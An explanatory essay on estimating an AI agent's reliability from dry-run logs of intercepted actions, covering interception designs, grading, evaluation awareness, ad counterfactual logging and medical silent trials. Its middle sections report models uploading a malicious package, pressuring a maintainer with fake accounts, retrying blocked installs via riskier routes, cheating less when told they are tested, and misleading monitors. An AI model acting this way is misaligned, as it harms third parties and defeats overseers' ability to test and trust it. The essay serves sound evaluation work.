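# Inferring an AI agent's real reliability from logs of actions it intended but never carried out

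## What a log of unexecuted actions contains, and what is inferred from it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as looking up a record, sending a message, moving money or deleting a file. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, reads the model's requests, runs them and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the model and harness together as the thing being tested. Each of the model's requests is a tool call, which has a fixed structure consisting of a tool's name and the values to run it with. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to tools, the call names the tool "search" and gives it one argument, "otters". The agent reads the result and makes further calls until the task ends.

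An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of calls and results in one task. It is distinct from the outcome, which is the resulting state of the world. As Anthropic points out, a booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

Companies that are unsure of a new agent often begin with a dry run, in which the agent works on real tasks while an intercepting layer stops its actions from taking effect. The operator keeps a record of what the agent tried to do, called the dry-run log. Dry runs are also called shadow mode, staged mode or silent trials. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to agents for small and medium-sized companies, ranks shadow mode above every other discipline in its 90-day plan for a first agent. In *agent-shadow-mode*, the developer Katta describes an agent that worked well in a sandbox, an isolated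 test environment, but then sent 140 emails in 12 minutes in production because a loop's stopping condition was off by one. Katta now dry-runs every new agent on real data first.

Inferring from a clean log that the agent can act without supervision requires assumptions that are not in the log, because the inference is about events that never happened.

### How the interception works

In an invented example, a shop wants an AI agent to handle complaints about orders. If a customer wrote that a $60 lamp had arrived broken, the agent would look up the order, decide on a refund, issue it and email the customer. Before letting the agent do this for real, the shop dry-runs it on 1,000 tickets. Human staff handle the same tickets for real, without seeing the agent's choices. The agent takes each ticket as it arrives, before staff touch it, because a day later the order record would already show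 any refund they had made.

On the lamp ticket, the agent first calls the order lookup, then calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount. The layer catches the refund call and writes a line to the log. In Katta's small library, the line holds the tool's name, the arguments, the time, a flag marking the call as a shadow call, and an empty field where the result would be. The layer then has to return a reply because the agent is waiting for a result. After reading the reply, the agent calls the email tool, and the layer catches that call too. The log now contains a refund and an email that the agent "intended" only in the sense that it emitted the requests. It contains no payment or reaction from the customer. Katta's log also leaves out the model's inputs and its reasoning between calls, so a reviewer who wants to know why the agent chose $60 needs a fuller trace.

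Dry runs differ most in what the layer returns. There are four kinds of answer:

- A fixed reply, such as "ok". Katta's library returns a stub that repeats the tool's name and arguments and adds the shadow flag.
- A recorded result. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "mock" replay in which a new model works through an old production case and receives exactly the tool outputs from the original run.
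- A result from a tool simulator, a program or language model that invents what the blocked call would have returned. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, test support agents at the bank Nubank this way. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) does the same for 281 tools from a production catalogue, on the grounds that live tools limit the rate of requests, put real customer data at risk and often lack an isolated test environment.
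- A real result, for calls that only read. The shop's layer can let the order lookup through, since looking changes nothing.

One dry run can mix real and simulated calls. In UiPath's *Configuring simulations for agent tools*, the developer can choose either kind for each tool. Similarly, the shop runs lookups for real, while refund and email calls just return "ok".

The layer also has to intercept every action. In Katta's library, a call that bypasses the wrapper runs. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording and replaying agent runs, documents a less obvious leak. Its replay mode replaced the model with stored responses but supplied no stored tool results, so a replayed agent tried to open a real network connection to the machine named in the recording. Eight of ten test replays failed to complete for this reason.

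GitHub (2026) guards against such leaks in Agentic Workflows, its service for running agents on code repositories, by giving agents read-only permissions by default. The service entered public preview in June. Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a gateway appends each requested operation to a file, and a separate job with write permission later reads the file and carries out the operations. GitHub's *Staged Mode* explains that in staged mode the agent completes its run, but the system skips every write and shows the operator a preview of what each issue, comment or code change would have contained. The operator can also stage one type of output and let the others go through.

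With this design, even in live operation, the agent gets back an identifier that, in the words of GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, "acknowledges recording, not execution success". A staged run and a live run therefore look much alike to the agent. But the agent also doesn't learn during the run whether its write worked, which is tolerable for filing an issue and less so for a refund that a second step depends on.

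### Two practices with similar names

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a LOG_ONLY mode for the permission rules, which it calls policies, that a gateway uses to check agents' calls to tools. According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, the system evaluates a rule in this mode on every request and logs the result, but never enforces the rule. Suppose the shop writes a rule against refunds over $200 and sets it to LOG_ONLY. If the agent issues a $250 refund, the customer gets the money, and the log records that the rule would have stopped it. This is nearly the reverse of a dry run, because the refund is real and only the block is hypothetical. AWS treats a sustained count of zero "decision flips", requests on which the rule would have changed the decision, as the key sign that the operator can switch the rule on. For the shop, zero flips would mean that the rule is unlikely to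 interfere with current traffic, but would not show whether any of the refunds were right.

The other practice lets the agent's writes happen where they can do no harm. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* describes four stages, in order: reports only, staged mode, "shadow evaluation", and writes to the live system. In shadow evaluation, the agent writes to a real but separate target, such as a spare repository. The name is confusing because most people use "shadow mode" to mean that nothing gets written. GitHub recommends staged mode where the main risk is a bad decision, and shadow evaluation where the risk lies in the writing itself, such as problems with permissions, duplicates or colliding runs. For the shop, the equivalent would be a test copy of the payment system. Unlike a log of intercepted calls, it would reveal that the refund tool rejects amounts without a currency code, but it wouldn't show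 whether the customer deserved the refund.

### Reliability, capability and agreement with staff

The shop wants to know the agent's reliability, which is the probability that an action or task of a stated kind ends acceptably when the agent executes it without human review. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions, and documented evidence. Their definition of failure includes both wrong results and unacceptable processes, such as unauthorized actions and privacy breaches.

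*One Step at a Time* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark modelled on the identity checks firms run on customers, an agent reached 31 to 49% of its correct answers without performing any of the prescribed verification steps. Reviewers can detect such omissions fairly well from a dry-run log. For example, they can see that the agent approved a refund without opening the order, even if the refund was due.

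An agent can be highly capable, at its best or on average, and still be unreliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They measure reliability along four dimensions: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and severity of harm. To measure whether outcomes are consistent, they run each task several times, calculate the share of runs that succeed, p, and average (2p − 1)² over the tasks. This measure can distinguish between two agents that both handle 90% of tickets correctly. If one always fails on the same tenth of tickets, say orders in foreign currency, then p is 1 or 0 for every ticket and its consistency is 1. If the other fails at random one time in ten on any ticket, its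 consistency is 0.64. The shop can route foreign orders to staff and trust the first agent with the rest, but it can't do the same for the second because any ticket might fail. A log with one run per ticket cannot separate the two agents, but a dry run makes it easy to repeat each ticket, since no customer gets two refunds.

Small failure rates also add up over a day's work. If failures are independent, an agent that gets 99% of tickets right has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 tickets without a mistake.

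The shop can read agreement with staff more directly from its log than any other figure, because staff handled the same tickets. Agreement is also commonly used as evidence. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a proposed standard for shared work between people and agents, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) list the agreement rate first among the evidence for moving an agent out of shadow mode. They also warn against treating human corrections of an agent's work as automatic ground truth, since reviewers can be inconsistent, biased or rushed.

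Suppose the only decision is whether to refund, staff were right on 950 of the 1,000 tickets, and the agent agreed with them on 940. If staff were right in all 60 disagreements, the agent was right on 890 tickets. If all 50 staff mistakes fell among the disagreements, the agent was right on 990. An agent with a 94% agreement rate could therefore be much worse than the staff or clearly better.

### From the log to a permission

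Suppose reviewers pass 970 of the shop's 1,000 logged tickets. The shop needs five premises to conclude from this that the agent will handle about 97% of tickets acceptably if the shop lets it act.

1. Same behaviour. Given the same information, the agent would make the same calls if they took effect. An agent that can tell it is in a dry run, and acts differently for that reason, breaks this premise. The clue may be in the answer itself: an agent that receives Katta's stub as its tool result can read the word "shadow" in it.

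2. Correct grading. A reviewer who never sees the outcome of an action reaches the verdict that the outcome would have supported. Errors of judgement break this one. A $60 refund for a broken lamp looks right on paper, and is wrong if the customer has already recovered the money through the card company.

3. Valid later steps. What the agent did after a made-up result is as good a guide as what it would have done after the real one. Here the trouble is false information. The layer answers "ok" to a refund that the real payment system would have refused, so the log contains a cheerful email and no evidence of how the agent copes with a refusal.

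4. Representative tasks. The logged tickets resemble, in kind and in proportion, the ones the agent will face once it has permission. A log from a quiet month breaks this premise if the agent goes live in the holiday season. So does a change in the agent, and Pan and colleagues accordingly want operators to retest the affected parts after any change of prompt, model or tool.

5. Enough entries. The log is long enough that a dangerous agent would probably have shown itself. Chance breaks this one. A blunder that occurs once in 5,000 tickets has an 82% probability of not appearing in 1,000.

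The premise about later steps is probably the hardest to satisfy in an agent that takes many steps. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran agents on tasks including simulated retail support and randomly sent each eligible tool call either to review or straight to execution. Their design accounts for the possibility that reviewing one call can change what the agent does next, including how many more calls it makes. The estimated effect of review on the final result varied substantially with the action and the state of the task. A dry run is a different intervention from review, because it blocks every write and invents the result.

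The five kinds of error enter the shop's figure as a sum:

observed clean share = true reliability + behaviour error + grading error + later-step error + task-mix error + sampling error

The errors can be positive or negative, and they can cancel. Only the sampling error tends to shrink as the log grows, so extending the dry run for another month addresses just one of the five premises. If reviewers wrongly pass 30 bad refunds in 1,000 tickets, they will wrongly pass about 60 in 2,000, and the shop's estimate will still be three percentage points too high, but with a narrower margin of error.

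The premises also matter more for some action classes than for others. An action class is a group of actions with similar consequences for which the operator grants permission as a unit. The order lookups in the shop's log actually ran, so a reviewer can inspect their results. Inferences about refunds and emails need all five premises.

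## Whether an agent behaves the same when its actions do not run

The first premise is that blocking an agent's actions does not change which actions it attempts. This can be false if an empty or odd result leads the agent to take steps it would not otherwise have taken. It can also be false if the agent infers that nothing is real and becomes more careful or less careful. An operator can often fix the first problem by returning more lifelike results, but the second is harder to fix because the agent may draw that inference from anything it can see.

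### Odd results and changed paths

Suppose the shop's agent refunds $60 for the lamp, gets an "ok" from the dry-run layer, and then looks up the real order. The order shows no refund because the first one never ran, so the agent issues another. A reviewer will mark this as a double payment, which makes the agent look careless, but with the real payment system it would have seen the first refund and stopped.

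Interception can also make an agent look safer than it is. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) studied what an agent does when it installs a "skill", a folder of written instructions for a new task. They work for Pheo and used a gate the company sells, which checks an agent's commands before they run. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 each skill's documentation, told it to install the skill and confirm that it worked, and allowed it at most four turns. They counted the skills for which the agent tried something the gate never permits without supervision, such as fetching a script from the internet and running it.

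In an early run, the agent tried a forbidden action in 4 of 54 skills, or 7%. In a later run, where the commands that the gate allowed actually ran in a throwaway container, it did so in 23 of 53, or 43%. Taneja and Weber think execution is the main cause of the difference. When they ran a pilot with execution disabled, the early pattern came back. The agent spent its turns testing whether its tools worked and never got as far as installing anything.

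If that explanation is right, the early log looked clean because the agent ran out of turns. The 7% figure is what one would expect if the agent was equally inclined to take forbidden actions in both runs, but only about one early run in six got as far as a typical later run. An operator can guard against this by calculating the rate of bad actions only over tasks in which the agent got far enough to choose whether to take one. The shop would leave out a ticket on which the agent looked up the order four times and stopped, since that ticket is no evidence of how the agent handles refunds.

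Taneja and Weber acknowledge most of the comparison's weaknesses. They changed more than one thing between the runs. The later run took one skill per publisher and included only skills whose documentation contained a forbidden action, which would raise the figure even if execution made no difference. They also did not keep the early run's software. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap (p = 0.000016), but with only two runs we cannot separate the effect of execution from the effect of the choice of skills. The pilot is the best evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't show how much of the 36-point gap the mechanism explains. The company also sells gates, so it benefits from a high rate of forbidden attempts, though it released the later run's software and every command recorded in that run.

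Running the commands didn't remove the problem entirely, because a container differs from a real user's machine. In one case the agent tried to install a skill with Homebrew, a common installation tool, and failed. It worked out that it was on Linux, then fetched and ran code from the network. On a developer's laptop the first attempt might have succeeded. In another case the gate held an ordinary installation command for review. The agent tried again through a third-party mirror, and the gate blocked that attempt as remote code execution. So an agent can respond to a failed or refused action by trying a worse one. If the shop's intercepting layer returned an error instead of "ok", the log might fill with store credits and apologetic emails that the agent would never have produced after a successful refund.

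### Suspicion that nothing is real

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as a system's ability to recognize that it is being tested, and evaluation invariance as how far its behaviour stays the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. If an agent is invariant, its awareness of a test does not make a dry-run log misleading.

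A little algebra shows why. Let *s* be the share of dry-run tickets on which the agent suspects that its actions aren't real, and *t* the share of live tickets on which it suspects the same. Let *a* be its rate of bad actions when it is suspicious and *b* its rate when it isn't. If the rates depend only on suspicion, and not on which tickets arouse it, then

dry-run bad-action rate − live bad-action rate = (s − t)(a − b)

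Suppose the shop's agent is suspicious on 40% of dry-run tickets and 10% of live ones, and issues bad refunds on 1% of tickets when suspicious and 4% otherwise. The bad-refund rate is then 2.8% in the dry run and 3.7% live. If suspicion made the agent careless instead, with the 1% and the 4% swapped, the rates would be 2.2% in the dry run and 1.3% live. The share of live tickets on which the agent is suspicious, *t*, need not be zero. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) notes that some models state that they are in a simulation even in deployment.

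Most published figures measure how often a model is suspicious. cheema cites Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos 5.2 model, in which readings of the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. For three earlier models, the figures were between 32% and 36%. But cheema found few if any estimates of whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. In the formula, this is roughly like having a value for *s* but not for *a* − *b*.

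A dry run probably arouses less suspicion than an audit with invented scenarios, because its tickets come from real customers. But even if no reply contains the word "shadow", a dry run still leaves clues, such as an order that never changes or a customer who never answers. Agents can be good at piecing such clues together. A summary on *Updates on AISI's work*, the blog of the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an agent that the institute placed in a sandbox in 2026. Despite the staff's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

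### The evidence on direction

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from security tests in which, unlike in a dry run, the agent's actions were real, although the testers expected them to be harmless. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. In its reasoning, the model described its surroundings as a simulation throughout.

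By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have used what the model wrote to make the strong claims it made in July about what the model believed. It had said roughly that the model was reckless because it thought nothing was real. When its researchers showed each tool result to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1%.

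The researchers also re-ran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan, adding signs that the system was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. The model stopped uploading the package by its original route only when the researchers added an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of runs.

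UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes a separate incident involving the same model. In July 2026, during a test by the institute, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards.

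Järviniemi and colleagues, who carried out the institute's investigation, replayed the case from just before the model submitted the code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four additions, the model said more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

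These replays were also a kind of dry run, since a simulator answered every tool call, and the model may have recognized that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it showed too much awareness of the simulation. But Mythos 5 first attacked on the real internet, so the simulator can't have caused the behaviour.

A plain statement stopped Mythos 5 in one investigation but not in the other, perhaps because of where the statement appeared in the context. Anthropic found that a reminder of the task's scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing in the context, and 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The institute's additions were inside a summary, and the model then had up to 50 turns to continue.

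A dry-run log might predict fairly well what an agent like Mythos 5 would do if its actions ran. Its actions changed little until the evidence about its surroundings was unmistakable, even though its descriptions of those surroundings changed a lot with the evidence. A reviewer should therefore trust the actions in such a log but not the explanations.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never attacked in the institute's replays. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it reasoned more often that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which generally leads models not to attack. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that tested this effect directly, using a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. When peralice added a line to the prompt telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour,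 Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and the chart covers one environment. But an agent that reacts like Fable 5.2 could produce an excellent dry-run log and then behave much worse live.

A dry run may also make an agent look more dangerous than it is. In a simulated replication of the PyPI case, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, against roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after stating that their environment was simulated, so they might behave better with real targets. But Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while attacking real systems, so the statement may be an excuse for the harmful actions rather than their cause. Anthropic is also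 cautious about how far the replication generalizes.

An operator therefore can't correct a dry-run log for test awareness by a standard amount. The bias might be close to zero or large in either direction, so the operator has to measure it for each agent. The incidents also don't show how large the bias would be in a shop, because they come from hacking tasks. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything.

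### What an operator can check

The most direct check is to run the same tickets with execution on and off in a disposable copy of the shop's systems. With execution on, refunds go through in the copy's database. With execution off, the layer intercepts them and returns its usual reply. The shop should reset the copy after each run. It should also keep the model, prompt, turn limit and tickets the same, which would avoid the main weakness in Taneja and Weber's comparison. It can then compare how often the agent attempts each class of action, how many steps it takes before its first write, and how many tickets end without a write. Agents vary from run to run even when nothing else changes, so the shop also needs two runs with execution off to measure that variation.

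The log can also show probing, meaning calls that test the tools or the environment and do nothing for the customer, such as a one-cent refund, the same call three times in a row, or a search through the agent's own configuration. Some checking is good practice, and a careful agent might look up an order after every refund in live use too. Probing is a warning sign if the agent does it more often with execution off than with it on.

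Neither check specifically tests the effect of suspicion. To do that, the shop can remove the word "shadow" from the reply, or add a sentence like peralice's to the prompt, and see whether the rate of bad refunds changes. It should count actions rather than ask the agent for its opinion. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether it might be causing real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers, and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note.

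The agent's reasoning, if the operator can see it, may show that it suspects a test, but this evidence is likely to become less dependable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Reasoning can also mislead its readers. Anthropic found that its offline monitors would have missed the PyPI incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A reviewer of a dry-run log is even more easily misled, because the agent is right when it writes that nothing is real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows that it knows it is in a simulation. For the shop, a fraudulent refund should count against the agent even if it first wrote "this is only a test".

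Suppose the shop runs 300 tickets with execution on and 300 with it off, and the agent issues 15 wrong refunds each time. If we treat the two sets as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about -3.5 to +3.5 percentage points. That rules out an effect as large as the gap between Taneja and Weber's two runs, but the true rate could still be 4% with execution off and 6% with it on. The shop would need about 3,800 tickets in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the wrong-refund rate from 2% to 3%.

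More tickets won't help if the agent finds the copy itself suspicious. It may then be equally suspicious with execution on and off, which would make *s* and *t* equal and the difference zero, however strongly suspicion affects its behaviour. A null result would show that blocking writes changes little inside the copy, but not whether the agent acts the same way with real customers. Varying the clues gives better evidence of invariance, provided there is some sign that the agent noticed them. Mythos 5 gave such a sign when it began to write that its target might be real.

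A null result also applies only to the model tested. On Fable 5.1, peralice's sentence had almost no effect, but an operator who assumed the same of Fable 5.2 would have been badly wrong.

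## Judging an action whose outcome was never observed

The second premise is that a reviewer can tell a good action from a bad one without seeing its outcome. Staff handled the lamp ticket, so whatever the customer did next was a response to what staff did. The agent's intended refund and email were never carried out, so nobody can observe what they would have led to.

Statisticians call the two results potential outcomes. For each ticket, *Y*(staff) is the result of what staff did, and *Y*(agent) is the result the agent's action would have had. The shop wants the average of *Y*(agent), but the dry run only produces *Y*(staff). Chalasani, Buchalter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual-based Incrementality Measurement in a Digital Ad-Buying Platform*, describe the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that we can never directly observe both potential outcomes for the same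 individual. In their example, 3% of the people who see an advert respond to it. If 2% of viewers would have responded anyway, the advert caused the responses of only 1%, but the 2% cannot be measured from data on those viewers alone, however much there is.

The problem is smaller where the agent and the staff chose the same action, because the result of the staff's refund is a good guide to the result of the agent's. Suppose they matched on 940 of the 1,000 tickets, and the shop later finds that 910 of those 940 ended well. The agent would have done well on at least 910 tickets and at most 970, depending on the 60 where it differed. If it had differed on 300 tickets, the range would be 30 percentage points wide instead of 6. A dry run is therefore less informative the more often the agent differs from the staff, which it has to do to improve on them.

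Two actions are the same only if they match in everything that affects the result. A refund issued within ten seconds and one issued after two days and a phone call may look identical in the payment system, but the customer might react to them differently.

### Agreement, verdicts and outcomes

The shop can grade a logged action by whether it matches what staff did, by a reviewer's verdict (a person's or another model's), or by the outcome, and these standards can conflict.

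If the lamp's buyer had already recovered the $60 through the card company, and staff made the same refund the agent had intended, both were wrong. The shop can discover the mistake when the card company notifies it, because staff actually carried out their refund. It should therefore wait a few weeks and check how the tickets where staff and the agent agreed turned out, instead of counting every match as a success.

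Another customer complains 35 days after ordering. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, so staff refuse. The parcel took 12 days to arrive and the written policy counts from delivery, so the agent decides to issue the refund. The agreement standard counts this as an error, but any reviewer with the policy can see that the agent was right without knowing the outcome.

Suppose the agent never asks for a photo of the damage. Each refund looks reasonable, and most of the customers are honest. If the agent actually issued these refunds, word might spread, and false claims might double within three months. The log can't show this, because no customer received a refund that way. Waiting doesn't help either, because the staff do ask for photos, and only the consequences of what they do will develop. A reviewer who thinks about incentives might foresee the problem but would be guessing at its size.

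### How much agreement is worth

A high agreement rate can be easy to achieve. If staff grant 94% of refund requests, an agent that grants every request will agree with them 94% of the time without reading any tickets.

In *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of whether models know when to act and when to ask first, a simple keyword rule agreed with human annotators more often than eight language models did. But the rule responded in the intended direction on only 9 of 48 matched pairs of scenarios, each designed to test whether a particular feature changes the decision. The shop could similarly run a ticket twice, once with a photo of a smashed lamp and once with a photo of an intact one. An agent that refunds both has failed the test, even if it agrees well with staff overall.

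Disagreement with a recorded decision can also be a poor sign of error. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) describes a small model that learned from a larger one to decide which caregivers a home-care service should contact. On 880 cases, the small model matched the recorded production decision in 803, or 91%. A professional scheduler judged the 77 disagreements without knowing which system had made which choice, and sided with the small model in 48 and with the production decision in 29. If the developers had treated the recorded decisions as correct, they would have counted all 77 as the small model's mistakes.

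The small model's rate of false approvals looked flat when measured against the larger model's decisions, but measured against the scheduler's labels it was 27%, compared with 20% for the larger model, although false rejections had fallen from 10% to 2%. For the shop, a shift from wrongful refusals to wrongful refunds could matter more than the total number of errors. The study used only one scheduler, though, and the 95% interval for the share of disagreements in which the scheduler agreed with the small model runs from 51% to 72%. The developers also note that people generally contact fewer caregivers than models do, even when all the candidates are suitable, so some of the "false approvals" may have been good choices.

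A pilot in Utah judges an AI system's higher-stakes decisions by whether physicians agree with them. The system, made by Doctronic, handles requests to renew prescriptions. Deseret News (2026) reported that before the pilot, Doctronic gave regulators a comparison in which the system's treatment plans matched those of physicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, a different task from renewing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician instead asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case. Either the first or the second physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

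The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks because physicians sought a second opinion only after a disagreement, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The second physicians sided with the system in about two thirds of the disputed cases, which suggests that the first physicians were often too strict or the second ones too lenient. To find out which, Doctronic could also send a sample of the agreed cases to a second physician. If those physicians objected to 5% of them, the share of renewals that passed both reviews would be about 86%.

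The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI doesn't ask about a new symptom, the physician may not learn of it. The shop's reviewers have the same problem if they see only what the agent looked up, so they should be able to open the customer's full record. They should also judge the agent's choice and the staff's without knowing which is which, as the scheduler did. Reviewers will still miss some failures, but the shop can measure how often they do and correct for it.

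The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorize every renewal in the first phase. Doctronic also rates the disagreements by medical risk, and about three months in, none of the reported cases was worse than "minor-to-moderate". These ratings are more informative than an agreement rate alone, because a hundred harmless disagreements may matter less than one dangerous one. But the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, since it had scheduled most of the outcome measures for later phases. The renewals that physicians authorized do have outcomes, which someone can eventually collect.

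### Adverts that nobody saw

Online advertisers also record actions they didn't take. They use this practice, called counterfactual logging, to find out whether an advert makes people buy things they wouldn't have bought anyway. They can't just compare people who saw the advert with people who didn't, because advertising platforms target people who are likely to buy.

Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016), in *Ghost Ads*, describe a version that they built at Google and tested with an online sports retailer. The retailer was advertising to people who had recently looked at its products. The method works as follows:

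1. The platform randomly assigns each user to a treatment group, which can see the retailer's advert, or a control group, which can't. In this experiment, 70% of users were in the treatment group.
2. When a user opens a page with space for an advert, the platform runs a simulated auction for the space. It includes the retailer's advert whichever group the user is in. If the advert wins, the platform logs a "predicted ghost ad", meaning that it expects this user to see the advert if the rules allow it.
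3. The platform then runs the real auction. For control users it leaves the retailer's advert out, so they see whichever other advert wins.
4. The analysts discard everyone who has no log entry. They compare what the remaining users in the two groups did after their first entry.
5. They divide the difference by the share of logged treatment users who actually saw the advert, which was 99.9%.

In symbols, if *L* = 1 marks a user with a log entry, *T* = 1 a user in the treatment group and *X* = 1 a user who saw the advert, the effect on an outcome *y* is

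(E[*y* | *L* = 1, *T* = 1] − E[*y* | *L* = 1, *T* = 0]) / Pr[*X* = 1 | *L* = 1, *T* = 1]

The experiment had 566,377 logged users over two weeks. The adverts raised visits to the retailer's site by 17.2% and sales by 10.8%.

Suppose we delete the treatment group. We still have 169,584 control users for whom the platform logged an advert they never saw, and we know what each of them bought. But we can't calculate the 10.8% from this, or even tell whether the adverts helped. The log identifies the people the advert would have reached, and to measure its effect, we have to compare them with similar people who saw it.

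A dry run gives the shop only a control group. For each ticket, the shop knows what the agent would have done and what happened without the agent, but not what the agent's action would have led to. It can use some of the staff's outcomes in place of the missing ones by applying importance weights, which count a recorded outcome more heavily if the agent was more likely than staff to take the action that produced it. This works only for actions that staff sometimes took.

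The log is still useful because it shows which cases to compare once some of the agent's actions do run. In *Ghost Ads*, comparing all users gave estimates with 6 to 16 times the variance of comparing only those the advert would have reached. *Zero to Hero*, a 2021 Airbnb paper by Deng, Kanai and colleagues, gives the rule of thumb that if a change can affect only 5% of users, restricting the comparison to them cuts the variance by a factor of about 20. The shop could likewise compare only the tickets on which its agent and staff differ, randomly choosing whose decision to carry out on each. If they differ on 6% of tickets, this would cut the variance by a factor of about 17.

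Spotify logs what an alternative recommendation system would have shown, drops the alternatives that look poor, and tests the promising ones on real users in a randomized experiment. Its *What is Counterfactual Logging?* recommends this approach because the causal claim comes from the experiment. It also warns that estimates from the logs become less reliable the more the alternative differs from the system that produced the data.

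Even the log of who would have seen an advert is fully comparable between the treatment and control groups only up to each user's first entry. A treatment user who clicks may get more adverts as a result, and one who buys drops out of the campaign. Control users aren't shown the advert and can't click on it, so the later entries in the two groups differ. Johnson and colleagues found this pattern and therefore used the first entry to select users.

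An effect measured in one setting may also change in another. In *Parallel Experimentation in a Competitive Advertising Marketplace*, Lin, Nair and colleagues (2019) ran experiments for 16 advertisers on the Chinese shopping platform JD.com, using a similar log to select users. For 7 of the 16, the estimated average effect of an advert changed sign depending on whether the closest rival was also advertising. Some of these reversals may be noise, but the overall pattern of interference was stronger among campaigns with a clear effect of their own. A refund's effect on a customer's loyalty might likewise depend on whether marketing has just sent them a voucher, which the refund agent's log would not record.

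### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals also use dry runs, often with better access to outcomes. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, define a silent trial as running an AI system inside a hospital's working systems without letting it affect patient care. Most such systems make predictions. If a model predicts that a patient has a disease and the clinicians never see the prediction, it can't influence the patient's later diagnosis, so researchers can score the prediction against that diagnosis.

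In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that reads ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys. The model was supposed to distinguish kidneys that recover by themselves from those with an obstruction that needs surgery. The researchers measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

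The model scored 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, which ran from August to December 2020 and covered 523 kidneys. At the threshold the researchers had chosen, it classified every kidney as obstructed.

The patients in the trial were younger than those in the training data, and the mix of left and right kidneys was different, but adjusting for both raised the score only to 0.51. The main problem was that the model had learned from JPEG images and the trial used PNG. When the researchers converted the trial images to JPEG, the score rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model with the trial data included and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where it scored 0.91. The second trial is the better evidence, because the researchers had found the fix by experimenting on data from the first.

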